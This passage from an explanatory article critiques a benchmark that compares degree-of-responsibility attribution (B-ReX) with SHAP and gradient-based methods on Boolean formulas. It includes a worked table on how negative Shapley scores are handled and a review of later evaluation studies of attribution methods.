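| Saliency | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.146 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.139 | 0.269 | 0.175 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.160 | 0.303 | 0.206 |

B-ReX was the most accurate for every size and both families of formula. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues attribute the poor Shapley results to XOR, where a true input can raise or lower the output depending on the other input, so an estimate depends heavily on which combinations the tool samples.

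### The yardstick favours one side

This benchmark treats responsibility as the correct answer, and responsibility is also what B-ReX estimates. A tool that computed SHAP scores perfectly would still lose points wherever SHAP and responsibility differ, as B-ReX would if the benchmark used exact SHAP scores instead. The results are therefore good evidence that B-ReX estimates responsibility well, but not that responsibility is the better measure.

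Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues justify choosing responsibility by pointing to a problem with an earlier benchmark by Tritscher and colleagues, which counted a variable as relevant only if it was decisive for the part of the formula it directly belongs to. In "true OR true", neither input is decisive, yet both seem to matter. This is a good argument against the earlier definition, but not against SHAP, which gives both inputs a positive score.

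Another test used fixed formulas from the earlier benchmark and measured how often each tool's top variables were exactly the relevant ones. This measure is a little more independent, although it still favours decisive tools. On a monotone formula with 10 variables, B-ReX was right 66 per cent of the time, sampled Shapley values 49 per cent and KernelSHAP 4 per cent. On one formula that joined two XORs with AND, Saliency (77 per cent) and DeepLift (73 per cent) did better than B-ReX (64 per cent).

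The difference between 49 and 4 per cent is suspicious, because both tools estimate Shapley values. Unless they filled in absent variables differently, at least one must have been far from the exact scores. All the Captum tools ran at their default settings, and Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues do not report how many samples the Shapley tools took or which value stood for an absent variable. Sampling was unnecessary, since 12 inputs have only 4,096 coalitions. If absent variables were set to "false", any variable that was already false would get a Shapley score of 0, even if changing it would have changed the output.

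Negative Shapley scores are another difficulty, because the divergence is defined only for shares that are zero or positive. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues do not explain how they converted the negative scores. Urbaniak and colleagues state that they ignore the sign when they compare SHAP with their own measure.

The choice of how to handle a score's sign can matter a great deal. The table below applies the divergence, with base 2 logarithms, to exact SHAP scores under fair coin flips. One column uses the scores' absolute values, and the other uses 0 for any score that points away from the actual output.

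| Classifier and instance | SHAP scores | Degrees of responsibility | Divergence, signs ignored | Divergence, opposing scores set to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 AND x2 at (1,1) | 3/8, 3/8 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 OR x2 at (1,1) | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 OR x2 at (1,0) | 3/8, −1/8 | 1, 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| x1 XOR x2 at (1,1) | −1/4, −1/4 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1) | 5/24, 2/24, 2/24 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

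In the third row, SHAP is either badly wrong or exactly right, depending on how the minus sign is treated. Exact SHAP scores handle XOR correctly in both columns, so the failures that Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues describe come from sampling or from the choice of background.

The two measures disagree in the last row, where SHAP loses points for ranking x1 above the others, although critics of responsibility think a score should do exactly that. The first two rows show that rescaling also removes the difference between AND and OR, so the benchmark scores don't reflect one of the main advantages of the degree of responsibility over a Shapley share.

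### What a neutral test would need

A neutral test would compute both measures exactly, on models small enough to allow it. Both would use the same background distribution and the same set of possible changes, and the researchers would decide in advance how to treat negative scores. They would have to judge the measures by a criterion that neither one defines, such as how well a person can use the scores to predict the model's next output.

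None of the later comparisons meets all of these conditions. Several judge an explanation by necessity (whether the output depends on the chosen features) and sufficiency (whether those features guarantee the output). *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) derives such a standard from Halpern's definition of a cause and acknowledges that few explanations fully meet it in practice. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applies a similar standard to LIME and SHAP, using data on oil and gas prospects. In some cases, a feature that LIME or SHAP ranked above another was not more necessary or more sufficient. Neither standard is neutral between responsibility and SHAP, because necessity is close to what responsibility measures, and SHAP was not designed to measure necessity or sufficiency.

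Yaacov and colleagues' tests of the AC4PM tool come closer in one respect, because they measure sufficiency, while the tool estimates responsibility from changes. Yaacov and colleagues add events in the order each tool ranks them until every recorded sequence that shares those events has the same prediction, and they prefer the ranking that needs fewer events. They report that AC4PM's explanations were consistently smaller than SHAP's, but their results do not support this. Across both types of model, SHAP's explanations were smaller in 11 of the 20 comparisons that SHAP completed. They leave a test against known right answers to future work.

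On a different measure, SHAP ranked first of four methods and LIME last. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each method's explanations into a simple predictor and measures how well it reproduces the original model's output. At predicting the real outcomes, the original models scored 0.917, the SHAP predictor 0.895 and the LIME predictor 0.845, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

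Responsibility was not among the four methods and would probably have done badly. These predictors add up the scores, which suits SHAP because its scores sum to the difference between the output and the average output. Degrees of responsibility have no sign and no fixed total, so their sum would not recover the output.

Researchers could also use human judgement to compare responsibility scores with Shapley scores. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research in the social sciences, suggests that people find an event a better explanation the more responsible it seems for the outcome. But none of these comparisons tested which scores helped people more by showing them both sets for the same decision.
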